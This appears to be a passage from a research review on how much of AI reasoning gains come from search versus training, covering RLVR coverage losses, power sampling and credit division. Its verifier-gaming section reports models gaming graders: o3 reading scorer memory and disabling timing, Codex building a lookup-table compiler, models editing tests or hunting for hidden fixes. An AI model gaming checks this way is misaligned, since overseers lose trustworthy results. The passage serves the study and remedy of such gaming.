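| Token limit | Base model's attempts cut off | DeepScaleR's attempts cut off | Crossover |
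|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, but not statistically supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Statistically supported |

A tight limit hid the crossover in this case, but it can also make trained models look worse than their base model. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL had more attempts cut off than their base model and fell behind it at every k up to 64. At 8,000 tokens, they were ahead on a single attempt, and the data didn't support a crossover for either.

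For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and allowed 32,768 tokens per answer. Each model made 128 attempts at each problem. The table gives the RLVR model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| RLVR model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
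| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | No |

All four models needed fewer attempts to succeed. The two small models, including ProRL with its longer training, then fell behind somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. The two larger models showed no clear loss at 128 attempts, but little or no clear gain either.

The larger models came from different developers and were trained differently, so size may not explain the difference. Nearly all the experiments in this dispute used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, because outsiders need access to a model both before and after training. The best models of late 2026 are stronger and may have had much more reinforcement learning, so these results are weak evidence about them.

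### Problems locked onto a wrong answer

Yang found that problems with the same starting difficulty can have very different outcomes after RLVR. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Once Yang allowed for this variation, the average hard problem became easier after RLVR, which counts against the obvious explanation for a crossover, that RLVR makes easy problems easier and hard problems harder.

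The late loss came from a small group of problems that the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the RLVR model never did. For each of the two small models, there were 33 such problems out of 1,060, or 3.1%. The counts also imply that each RLVR model solved 11 or 12 problems that the base model missed, so RLVR lost more problems than it gained. Some of the changes in both directions are luck, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 28% chance of failing all 128.

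Yang reports that removing the 33 problems eliminates the crossovers. At 128 attempts this is guaranteed, because the removal deletes every problem that only the base model solved. Further attempts provide better evidence. In an earlier evaluation, the base model solved 22 problems that the ProRL model did not. Yang gave the ProRL model 4,352 attempts at each, and it still failed to solve 13 of them.

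The model's answers to the 33 problems were properly formatted, and more than 99% ended normally. Just over half gave the same wrong answer to a given problem, compared with about a third on similarly hard problems that the model could still solve. On one geometry problem, the model found the overlap it needed to correct for, then treated the correction as doubtful and returned to the wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts.

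ProRL usually failed even when given most of a correct solution. For nine of these problems, Yang started ProRL's answer with the opening of a correct solution by the base model. ProRL never succeeded when given the first 128 tokens. It succeeded 2.3% of the time with 2,048 tokens and 17.2% of the time with 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the entire solution.

A simple calculation suggests how a model can get locked into a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 10% on each of two problems. On the first, a single wrong answer has the other 90%, while on the second, 90 wrong answers have 1% each. If we sharpen both distributions by squaring every probability and rescaling to a total of 100%, the right answer falls to 1.2% on the first problem and rises to 53% on the second. Yang derives the same effect for an idealised form of RLVR. The reward counteracts it, but only when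 the model's attempts during training include a success.

### A controlled test with 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in many ways, so Yang also trained five models from the same starting point, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO with different settings for 100 updates each. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate reference solutions to 1,405 problems. Yang tested the models on 3,000 new problems, with 256 attempts at every problem and another 4,096 at the 700 hardest.

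With one attempt, a GRPO model led the base model by 23 percentage points, and the fine-tuned model led the base model by 12. By around 200 attempts, all four GRPO models had fallen behind the base model, and at 4,096 attempts they still trailed it by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. The fine-tuned model stayed ahead of the base model throughout, and led it by 24 problems at 4,096 attempts.

This is the most demanding test here of whether RLVR makes new problems solvable at a realistic budget, and it found no net gain, though the loss was very small. Only one of the four crossovers met Yang's strict standard, and by 4,096 attempts the uncertainty range for each GRPO model included zero difference. The training was 17 to 30 times shorter than that of DeepScaleR or ProRL, so the experiment provides little evidence about what longer training can do.

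The number of different answers the models gave helps explain the difference between the two kinds of training. The base model averaged 18.2 different answers per problem. GRPO reduced this to about 4, and fine-tuning reduced it to 8.6. Fine-tuning also gave the model solutions it had not written itself, much as distillation and Cai and colleagues' teacher did. In all three cases, the range of problems the model could solve grew when training supplied outside information.

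Yang also tried to predict the results at 4,096 attempts from the first 256. The prediction had the wrong sign for the fine-tuned model and for one of the GRPO models. The first 256 attempts give too little information about problems that a model solves far less often than once in 256 attempts.

### Whether sampling can replace training

If RLVR only sharpens the base model's distribution, sampling from a sharpened version of that distribution should give the same improvement without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using "power sampling", which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

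Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect, making probable tokens more likely, but it sharpens only one token at a time. Suppose a model produces one solution 40% of the time, and two others that share a different opening 30% of the time each. If we raise the probabilities of the two openings to the power of 4 and rescale them to sum to 1, the model picks the first opening 16% of the time, because the other is more probable overall. If we do the same to the probabilities of complete answers, it picks the first opening 61% of the time, because that opening leads to the most probable single solution.

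Karan and Du approximated the sharpened distribution because computing it exactly would require listing every possible answer. Their method writes an answer in blocks. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random point in the text, rewrites everything from there, and decides whether to keep the new version mainly by comparing the probabilities that the base model gives the two versions. It needs no verifier, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

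| Base model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

On the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 86% of the improvement from GRPO. Lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, recovered more than half. Power sampling also beat GRPO on programming exercises, though the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics. With many attempts on MATH-500, power sampling matched the base model's coverage, while GRPO's coverage levelled off. These results support the view that RLVR mostly makes existing solutions easier to find, at least on problems of this difficulty.

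Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question why power sampling works. They found that the available samplers, including Karan and Du's, do not get close to the sharpened distribution with a practical amount of compute. The samplers mostly keep the most probable text they have found and discard the rest. A simpler method, which generates several answers in parallel and periodically copies the most probable ones, reproduced most of the gains of a later, faster sampler. They also trained a model to match the sharpened distribution directly, which improved on low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks.

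Power sampling is therefore better understood as another kind of guided search, one that uses the model's own probabilities instead of a verifier. It can replace some training, but the search then has to be run for every question. It also depends on the base model giving correct solutions a higher probability than wrong ones, which is less likely on hard problems.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on harder problems. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its accuracy on one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling gave no consistent improvement on the AIME, either for this model or for one with 8 billion parameters, and it produced more answers that ended in repetition or without a result. The sampler may not have reached the sharpened distribution, so this experiment counts against power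 sampling as a practical replacement for RLVR more than against the idea that RLVR sharpens the distribution.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the specific choices behind the improvement. They ran the base and GRPO models side by side on the same text. The base model continued as usual except where the two models' most probable next tokens differed, in which case the researchers used the GRPO model's token. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from GRPO.

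Part of the effect came from the first word, which was usually "Alright" in the GRPO model's output. Forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the gain. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the base model's own most probable token at the disagreements, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so the borrowed tokens did more than make the model follow its own best guess.

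The change is larger than the 4% figure suggests. An average answer contained about 250 borrowed tokens, and each affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. The answers also nearly doubled in length, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, close to the GRPO model's 6,500. Much of the benefit may therefore come from getting the base model to explore and check more within a single attempt. If so, GRPO made the model better at using search and also reduced the number of attempts it needed.

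These single-attempt tests concern how RLVR reduces the number of attempts a model needs to succeed. Zhang and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The combined method solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the GRPO model alone. Drawing some complete answers from each model, in proportions that gave the same single-attempt accuracy, did no better than the GRPO model. The combined method has to run both models at every step, so the comparison does not hold compute equal. But it shows that a model can have nearly all of GRPO's single-attempt accuracy while losing less variety across many attempts.

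## Verifier gaming under search and training

Search returns the highest-scoring candidate, and RLVR reinforces whatever the verifier marks correct. If the verifier has a flaw, both favour candidates that exploit it. Most papers call this reward hacking or cheating. It can happen by luck or by skill, which need different remedies.

### Gaming by selection and gaming by skill

In *gaming by selection*, an attempt exploits a flaw in the verifier by chance, and the search keeps it because it scores well. Suppose one attempt in 2,000 exploits the flaw and outscores every attempt that doesn't. The search will then return an exploit 0.4% of the time with eight attempts and 98% of the time with 8,000.

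In *gaming by skill*, the model exploits a flaw in the verifier because it recognises the flaw or has learned in training to look for flaws of that kind. The exploit appears within the first few attempts, so allowing more attempts adds little.

Greater competence protects against gaming by selection only if honest work can score as high as the exploit. This is possible with a pass-or-fail verifier, which ranks exploits and correct answers equally. If a model exploits the flaw in 1% of attempts and solves the problem honestly in 50%, about 2% of its passing attempts are exploits. On a harder problem that it solves honestly in only 0.5% of attempts, exploits make up two thirds of the passing attempts. As with the accuracy ceiling from honest mistakes, this share does not depend on the number of attempts. If the verifier instead gives scores and honest work cannot reach the exploit's score,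 greater competence does not protect against this kind of gaming.

When gaming a verifier takes skill, a more competent model can find more flaws to exploit, but it can also solve more tasks properly without exploiting them. The behavior rewarded in training may matter more than either effect.

### A scheduler that skipped most of its work

The best-documented case of gaming by selection comes from the evolutionary systems that Oved and colleagues compared. In one task, programs choose the order in which a database runs its transactions, aiming to finish as soon as possible. Each program receives three workloads of 100 transactions and scores 1,000,000/(1 + total time). The scorer checked that a schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained every transaction in the workload.

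AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99. It finished in 46 units of time and scored 21,277, while the best complete schedule took 227 and scored 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program completed two workloads and dropped only about 45 transactions from the third. It scored 4,973, which was close enough to the best complete schedule's score that the number alone gave little reason to doubt it.

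Only two of AdaEvolve's forty seeds, each a separate run of 200 programs, ended with the extreme exploit. Someone running three seeds would have had about a 15% chance of including at least one of them. The exploit also inflated AdaEvolve's average score per seed, which was the highest at 4,766. If both exploiting seeds scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, below the averages of both rival systems.

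The search discovered the exploit only twice in 8,000 programs, but the exploit then spread because guided search picks high-scoring programs as parents. Oved and colleagues found that in the worst seed, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as the exploit. Independent sampling would still have returned the exploit if it had found one, but it would not have used the rest of its budget to copy it.

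The researchers then re-ran the programs and counted only those that placed every transaction. In the token-matched comparison, AdaEvolve's best score fell from 5.06 times that of independent sampling to 1.02 times, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 times to 1.02. EvoX, whose winning programs had all placed every transaction, stayed at 1.04 and moved from last place to first.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-5 mini, the same audit found no scheduling exploits among 118 winning programs. An exploit this rare can easily fail to appear, so a clean result with one model is weak evidence that the scorer is sound. The scorers for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, which inspect the finished arrangement, let through no exploits among 120 winners each.

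### The optimizer's curse and overoptimisation

Selection can mislead even when the verifier has no definite flaw. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if every score is a true value plus random error, the option with the highest score probably has an error in its favor. Its score therefore overstates its value on average, even if the scores are unbiased across all options.

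The harm from this depends on the size of the largest errors. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 10 scores averages 2.2 and the highest of 1,000 averages 4.6. Half of the score is error in both cases, but true quality still rises from 1.1 to 2.3, so the longer search is worthwhile. If huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, nearly all of the winning score is error, and the winner's true quality may be no better than average. The scheduling exploit is an extreme example, since the missing check was worth about 17,000 points and the winners that didn't exploit it differed by far less.

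Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for learned judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one large reward model as the true judge, trained other reward models to imitate it, and used the imitations to pick the best of n answers. They needed a measure of how hard a search had pushed, and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between two probability distributions. For picking the best of n, the distance between the selected answers and the model's ordinary answers is

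distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms and no tied scores. The formula follows from ranks. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given one. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while for the best of n its density is n · u^(n−1). The distance is the average of log(n · u^(n−1)) over selected answers. That equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n.

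Eight attempts give a distance of 1.2, and 8,000 give 8.0. A search needs a distance of log 2,000, or 7.6, to return a one-in-2,000 exploit every time, so eight attempts are far too few and 8,000 are just enough. The distance grows by only about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in attempts, regardless of the verifier's quality, but the verifier determines whether that distance leads to better answers or to exploits.

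In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score first rose with selection and then fell. They fitted it with the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the distance and α and β are constants for each judge. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the distance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats this pattern of rising score and falling performance as its sign of overoptimisation. It warns that the pattern misses some cases, because an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the score without changing the quality of the work.

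More recent experiments with coding agents also show the gap growing with the budget. In an early version of *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents speed up 43 small GPU programs. The agents saw only how fast each program ran in isolation, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up the training of a full model. The share of tasks with an apparent gain but no real one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Part of that rise is unavoidable, because a task can't count until the agent achieves an apparent gain, and more tasks reach that point as the search continues. Not every such case is an exploit, because a legitimate improvement to one program may not speed up the full model's training.

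Verifier gaming in one *SpecBench* run involved both the model's skill and selection by the search. The agent Codex, tasked with writing a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table-based program.

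### How training makes rare exploits common

RLVR training makes many attempts. With 8 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, an exploit that occurs once in 2,000 attempts will turn up about 40 times. On hard problems, GRPO reinforces each exploit as strongly as it would a rare correct answer, so the model learns to repeat exploits it first found by chance.

*Kevin* (2025), a study of training models to write programs for graphics chips, found that a 7-billion-parameter model often gamed the verifier in early experiments, for example by copying the reference program it was supposed to replace. The model could not write correct programs, so the exploits were probably the only attempts to receive any reward. Starting from a more capable 32-billion-parameter model helped, but this model also gamed the verifier by rewriting simple operations and leaving the ones worth optimising to the existing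 library. The researchers stopped this by giving zero reward to any answer that called the library's functions.

A model that learns to game a verifier on one task can carry the behaviour over to new tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a task in which they could overwrite the code that checked their answers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gamed the tests on 4% of HumanEval's programming exercises before this training and on 41% after it. On HumanEval it used a different trick, writing the expected outputs of visible tests into the program. The models seem to have learned to look for exploits in general, not just to repeat one.

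*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tests whether coding models try to game tasks even when gaming cannot succeed. Gui gave models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, with no internet access and with every trace of the later fix removed from the project's history. Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway, looking through later versions of the code, then the raw storage of the version-control system, then the rest of the disk. Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments where the answer was available, and their repeated searching when there was nothing to find supports that view. But Gui's most serious category also includes listing the installed packages and libraries, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons, so the count probably includes some legitimate work.

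### Gaming rates in 2025 and 2026

METR, which evaluates frontier models, drew wide attention to gaming by skill in mid-2025. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the function the scorer used for timing. When o3 was asked afterwards whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times.

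METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 gamed 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed every run. METR suspects the difference was partly because models could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. Instructions had little effect in METR's results for one task, which Rogero reproduces in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). o3 planned an exploit in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, these differences could be due to chance.

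Gaming is often hard to tell from honest success. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by changing the tests to contradict the written task. They told models to follow the task, so any program that passed had to be gaming the tests. On real software issues, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected output was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short programming exercises with one wrong expected output, it passed only 2.9%.

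*ImpossibleBench* also found that average gaming on the contradictory software tasks rose from 33% to 38% when models could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed. If each of ten submissions had an independent 33% chance of gaming the tests, the total would have been 98%. Gaming therefore depended mostly on the model and the task, as expected if models game tests through skill, and luck over repeated attempts added little.

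Newer measurements cover models from 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models tested sometimes broke the rules on hacking tasks, which required them to find a hidden string without leaving the permitted systems. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) give two of the rates. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for impossible coding problems. Rogero collects results from METR and from Cursor, a coding-tool company.

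| Model | Tasks | Rate of gaming | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | AISI's hacking tasks | 14.1% of runs | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI's hacking tasks | 7.8% of runs | ThreatCluster |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt against gaming | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45.0%, or 37.5% with a prompt against gaming | *Reward Hacking* |
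| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode (recreating a program without its source code) | About 80% of attempts | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro (real software issues) | 63% of successes | Rogero |

These rates are not comparable across tasks. AISI counts attempts to break the rules, successful or not, and its automated monitor may miss some. Cursor's figure counts only successes, and relies on another model to judge whether the agent retrieved a known fix or worked one out. Tests with impossible problems show what a model does when it has no honest way to pass, not how often it games ordinary work.

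Gaming can also make measurements of a model's ability almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more gaming than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. How it counted the gamed runs changed the estimate more than most changes of model would. The estimate was 11.3 hours with those runs counted as failures, more than 270 hours with them counted as successes, and 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, with them discarded. METR considered none of these estimates reliable.

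### Whether better models game more

There is evidence that gaming rises with capability. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents in nine settings where the score differed from the real goal. Larger models and longer training tended to bring higher scores but worse performance on the real goal, and in four settings the change was sudden. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally gamed impossible tasks more often, and Rogero reports that Cursor found the same, except among GPT models.

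Other results point the opposite way, with newer or stronger models gaming less. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 gamed less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Mythos Preview gamed impossible problems less than Opus 4.6. In *SpecBench*, all the models passed nearly all of the visible tests, but the weaker ones failed many more of the hidden tests. AISI found no clear trend and concluded that the details of training probably matter a great deal.

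Some of this disagreement comes from what each study counts. *SpecBench* measures the difference between visible and hidden test results, and deliberate exploits are rare in it. A more typical failure is a database program whose features work separately but not together. In one case, such a program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Weak models write more programs like this because they are worse programmers. *ImpossibleBench* uses tests that no honest solution can pass, so even a better programmer has to game them to pass.

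How hard a task is for the model explains more of the results. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with both an honest solution and a shortcut. Gaming rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but models that almost never gamed the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Gui's attempts to find the answer were also concentrated on the hardest problems. On a fixed set of tasks, gaming should therefore fall as models improve, but in practice it may not, because people give better models harder work.

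Training appears to matter at least as much. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shares its architecture and initial training with DeepSeek-V3, which gamed only 0.6% of Thaman's tasks. The main difference is that developers trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and V3 mostly on worked examples. Other parts of their training also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but raw capability is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

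### Closing the flaw

The most direct remedy for gaming is to remove the opportunity. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to search a large log file for certain entries, which takes about eight steps. In one o3 run, the agent instead copied the answers in two steps from a file the grader had left in a nearby folder. When that folder was removed, the same agent searched the log. Across Thaman's tasks, changes like this cut gaming by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without lowering the success rate.

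Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from models almost eliminated successful gaming but also hurt honest performance, since programmers learn from failed tests. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped models from editing them, but models could still write programs that recognised particular tests. Giving models a way to report a faulty task reduced GPT-5's gaming from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

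A developer who discovers an exploit during training can penalise the model or repair the scorer. METR recommends repairing the scorer. A penalty applies only to exploits the monitor detects, so it also favours exploits the monitor misses.

Asking the model to identify its own gaming is less reliable. AISI found that when models had broken rules, they judged this to be wrong less than half the time. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had agents review their own search histories for signs of gaming. Reviewing after each apparent improvement reduced the share of false gains from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics-chip tasks, but increased it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of optimisation problems.

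### Held-out checks and audits

A held-out check is a test that the search never sees. One such check caught the lookup-table compiler immediately, but a held-out check covers only what its author thought to include. Anthropic's Claude built another C compiler under human supervision, and it passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found that it passed 97.8% of their visible tests but 83.3% of their hidden ones. The hidden score was lower mostly because the compiler accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected, and the standard suite contained only valid programs. A held-out check that misses the same cases as the main verifier will give an exploit the same high score. A check also stops being held out if developers repeatedly use its results to choose between candidates.

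Moving the hidden tests into the verifier is not a reliable fix either. When *SpecBench* showed agents tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. The extra tests helped when the agent could do the work but had received no signal to do it.

Re-running the winner on fresh data removes most of the optimizer's curse by correcting for lucky scores, but it cannot detect an exploit that works every time. In Cloudcast, a data-copying task in Oved and colleagues' work, the scorer calculated a plan's cost from prices supplied by the program being scored. Re-running such a program reproduced the false cost. Oved and colleagues caught the exploit only by comparing the program's version of the network with the real one. An audit therefore has to examine something that the original scorer did not check.

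Auditing the best candidates first saves a lot of work, because an exploit affects the result only if it wins. Oved and colleagues went through each seed's programs in order and re-ran a program only if it would beat the best one that had passed the audit. This took about six re-runs per seed instead of 200. However, an audit after the search cannot recover the legitimate programs that the search would have found without the exploit. The researchers had to drop three seeds because all the top programs they had kept were exploits. Checking each new best program during the search would avoid this.

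High scores don't reliably show how often a model attempts gaming. METR first inspected o3 runs with suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench. It then read every run on the affected tasks and found far more cases, because many exploits had failed. On tasks that only pass or fail, a gamed success has the same score as an honest one, so METR used another model to flag suspicious runs. In a comparison on an older model's runs, the monitoring model and the high-score method both found the same two cases. The monitoring model found two more, and the high-score method found one that the monitoring model missed.

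Capping the search budget reduces gaming by selection. But choosing a safe cap requires an estimate of how often exploits occur, and it takes about 6,000 audited attempts with no exploits to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. A cap also rules out legitimate improvements that more search would find, and it leaves the verifier's flaw in place for the next, larger search. It does almost nothing against a model that games the task on its first attempt.

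### Reviewing formal statements

With a formal proof checker, the weak point is the statement being proved, which may not match the intended theorem. Search makes this problem worse if the system can choose its own formal translation of the theorem. Suppose 1% of translations contain an error that makes the statement trivial, and the model proves a faithful translation once in 10,000 attempts. If the system tries many translations and keeps whichever one it can prove, about 99% of its results will be valid proofs of trivial statements instead of the intended theorem.

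If people write and review a single statement before the search begins, the number of attempts no longer matters, because every attempt has to prove that statement. The reviewer needs to read every definition the statement depends on, which can run to thousands of lines, but not the proof, which may be just as long. Reviewers can test the definitions by proving simple facts that should follow from them and by trying small or extreme cases, such as zero. These tests can expose a mistaken definition, but passing them does not guarantee that the statement is the intended one.

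## Ways to divide credit between search and competence

Even with a sound verifier, dividing credit for a success between search and the model requires choosing a baseline (the weaker system used for comparison) and a scale for measuring the improvement over it.

### One result, several answers

This example uses invented numbers. A weak model has a per-attempt success rate, p, of 0.0001 on some problem, and a strong model has a p of 0.01. Each makes either one attempt or 1,000, and a perfect verifier picks out any correct answer. The pass@k formula gives these chances of success:

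| | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| Strong model | 1% | 99.996% |

Moving from the weak model with one attempt to the strong model with 1,000 attempts raises the chance of success by almost 100 percentage points. If the extra attempts come first, they add 9.5 points and the better model then adds 90.5. If the better model comes first, it adds 1 point and the extra attempts then add 99. Search therefore gets either about a tenth of the credit or nearly all of it, depending on the order. Whichever change comes second gets most of the credit, because each adds much more once the other is in place.

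The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, deals with this by averaging a factor's contribution over every possible order. Averaging over the two orders here gives search about 54 points and competence about 46. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used this method to divide progress in image recognition between algorithms, computing power and data, and most of its estimates of computing power's share fell between 30% and 55%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied it to language models and found weak support for the view that computing power had mattered more than algorithms since 2014.

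The average treats both factors evenly, but few practical decisions depend on it. Someone who already has the strong model and wants to know how much search adds needs the 99-point figure, while someone who can only get the weak model needs the 9.5-point figure.

The answer also depends on the scale. One alternative to percentage points is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Another is the logarithm of the expected number of correct attempts (p times the number of attempts). On this scale the order makes no difference, because the factors of 1,000 and 100 add as three and two orders of magnitude. The table gives search's share of the credit on each scale.

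| Scale | Search added first | Search added last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10% | 99% | 54% |
| Log-odds | 36% | 76% | 56% |
| Log of expected correct attempts | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The last scale gives as much credit for raising the expected number of correct attempts from 10 to 1,000 as for raising it from 0.1 to 10, though the first change hardly affects the chance of success.

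The shares also depend on the number of attempts and the choice of baseline. With 100,000 attempts, the weak model would succeed 99.995% of the time, and search's average share, calculated in percentage points, would rise to 99.5%. If the baseline were the weak model with 1,000 attempts, search would get no credit for the strong model's success with 1,000 attempts, because both systems would have had the same number of attempts.

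Studies of training face the same difficulty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for 88% of the gains in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023, measured on a log scale. Both innovations improve efficiency more at larger compute scales, so much of the progress that earlier studies credited to better algorithms may have depended on increases in compute. The estimated gain also changes with the reference point used for comparison.

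### The limit on brute search

There is a simple limit on how much independent sampling can contribute. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances:

1 − (1 − p)^k ≤ kp

Making k attempts raises the chance of success at most k-fold. If we measure improbability in bits, where each bit is one halving of the probability, an outcome with probability p has an improbability of −log₂ p bits, and k attempts can make up at most log₂ k of them. Ten thousand attempts can make up about 13 bits, a million about 20 and a billion about 30.

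For comparison, suppose a task requires one particular string of 100 symbols from an alphabet of 64. A generator that picks each symbol at random has a 1 in 64¹⁰⁰ chance of producing it, or 600 bits. Real tasks usually have many acceptable answers, but even if 2¹⁰⁰ strings were correct, the chance would still be 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰, or 500 bits. The generator would almost certainly fail even with ten thousand attempts.

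Now suppose a model produces the required string once in 8,192 attempts, which is 13 bits. With 10,000 attempts, it has a 70% chance of success. Compared with the blind generator, the model's competence contributed 587 bits and search at most 13. Compared with a single attempt by a slightly weaker model, which produces the string once in 32,768 attempts, competence contributed only 2 bits, and search accounts for most of the difference. These numbers are also only illustrations, but they show that the same success can accurately be described as "mostly the model" or "mostly search", depending on the baseline.

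The limit applies when attempts are independent and the verifier only passes or fails each one. If the verifier instead reported how many symbols were correct, a program with no skill could change one symbol at a time, keep each improvement, and find the whole string in at most about 6,300 attempts. Search would then have accounted for all 600 bits, using information from the verifier. Some of the credit for a guided search therefore belongs to whoever designed the score.

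### Two analyses of the same models

Estimates for real systems disagree for similar reasons. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the second was the first with added reinforcement learning for reasoning. Claude 3.7 scored higher the more tokens it used, so Ord drew a trend line through its scores to estimate its score at Claude 3.5's token count. Ord credited the improvement over Claude 3.5 at that token count to training, and the rest to longer reasoning.

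| Benchmark | Gain from training | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had used the same pair of models in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and found a roughly even split between training and reasoning. It measured each gain by how much more initial training Claude 3.5 would have needed to match it, rather than in percentage points. It also credited training with everything Claude 3.7 gained with its extended thinking turned off. In that mode the model still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, and Ord counted the benefit of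 those tokens as longer reasoning.

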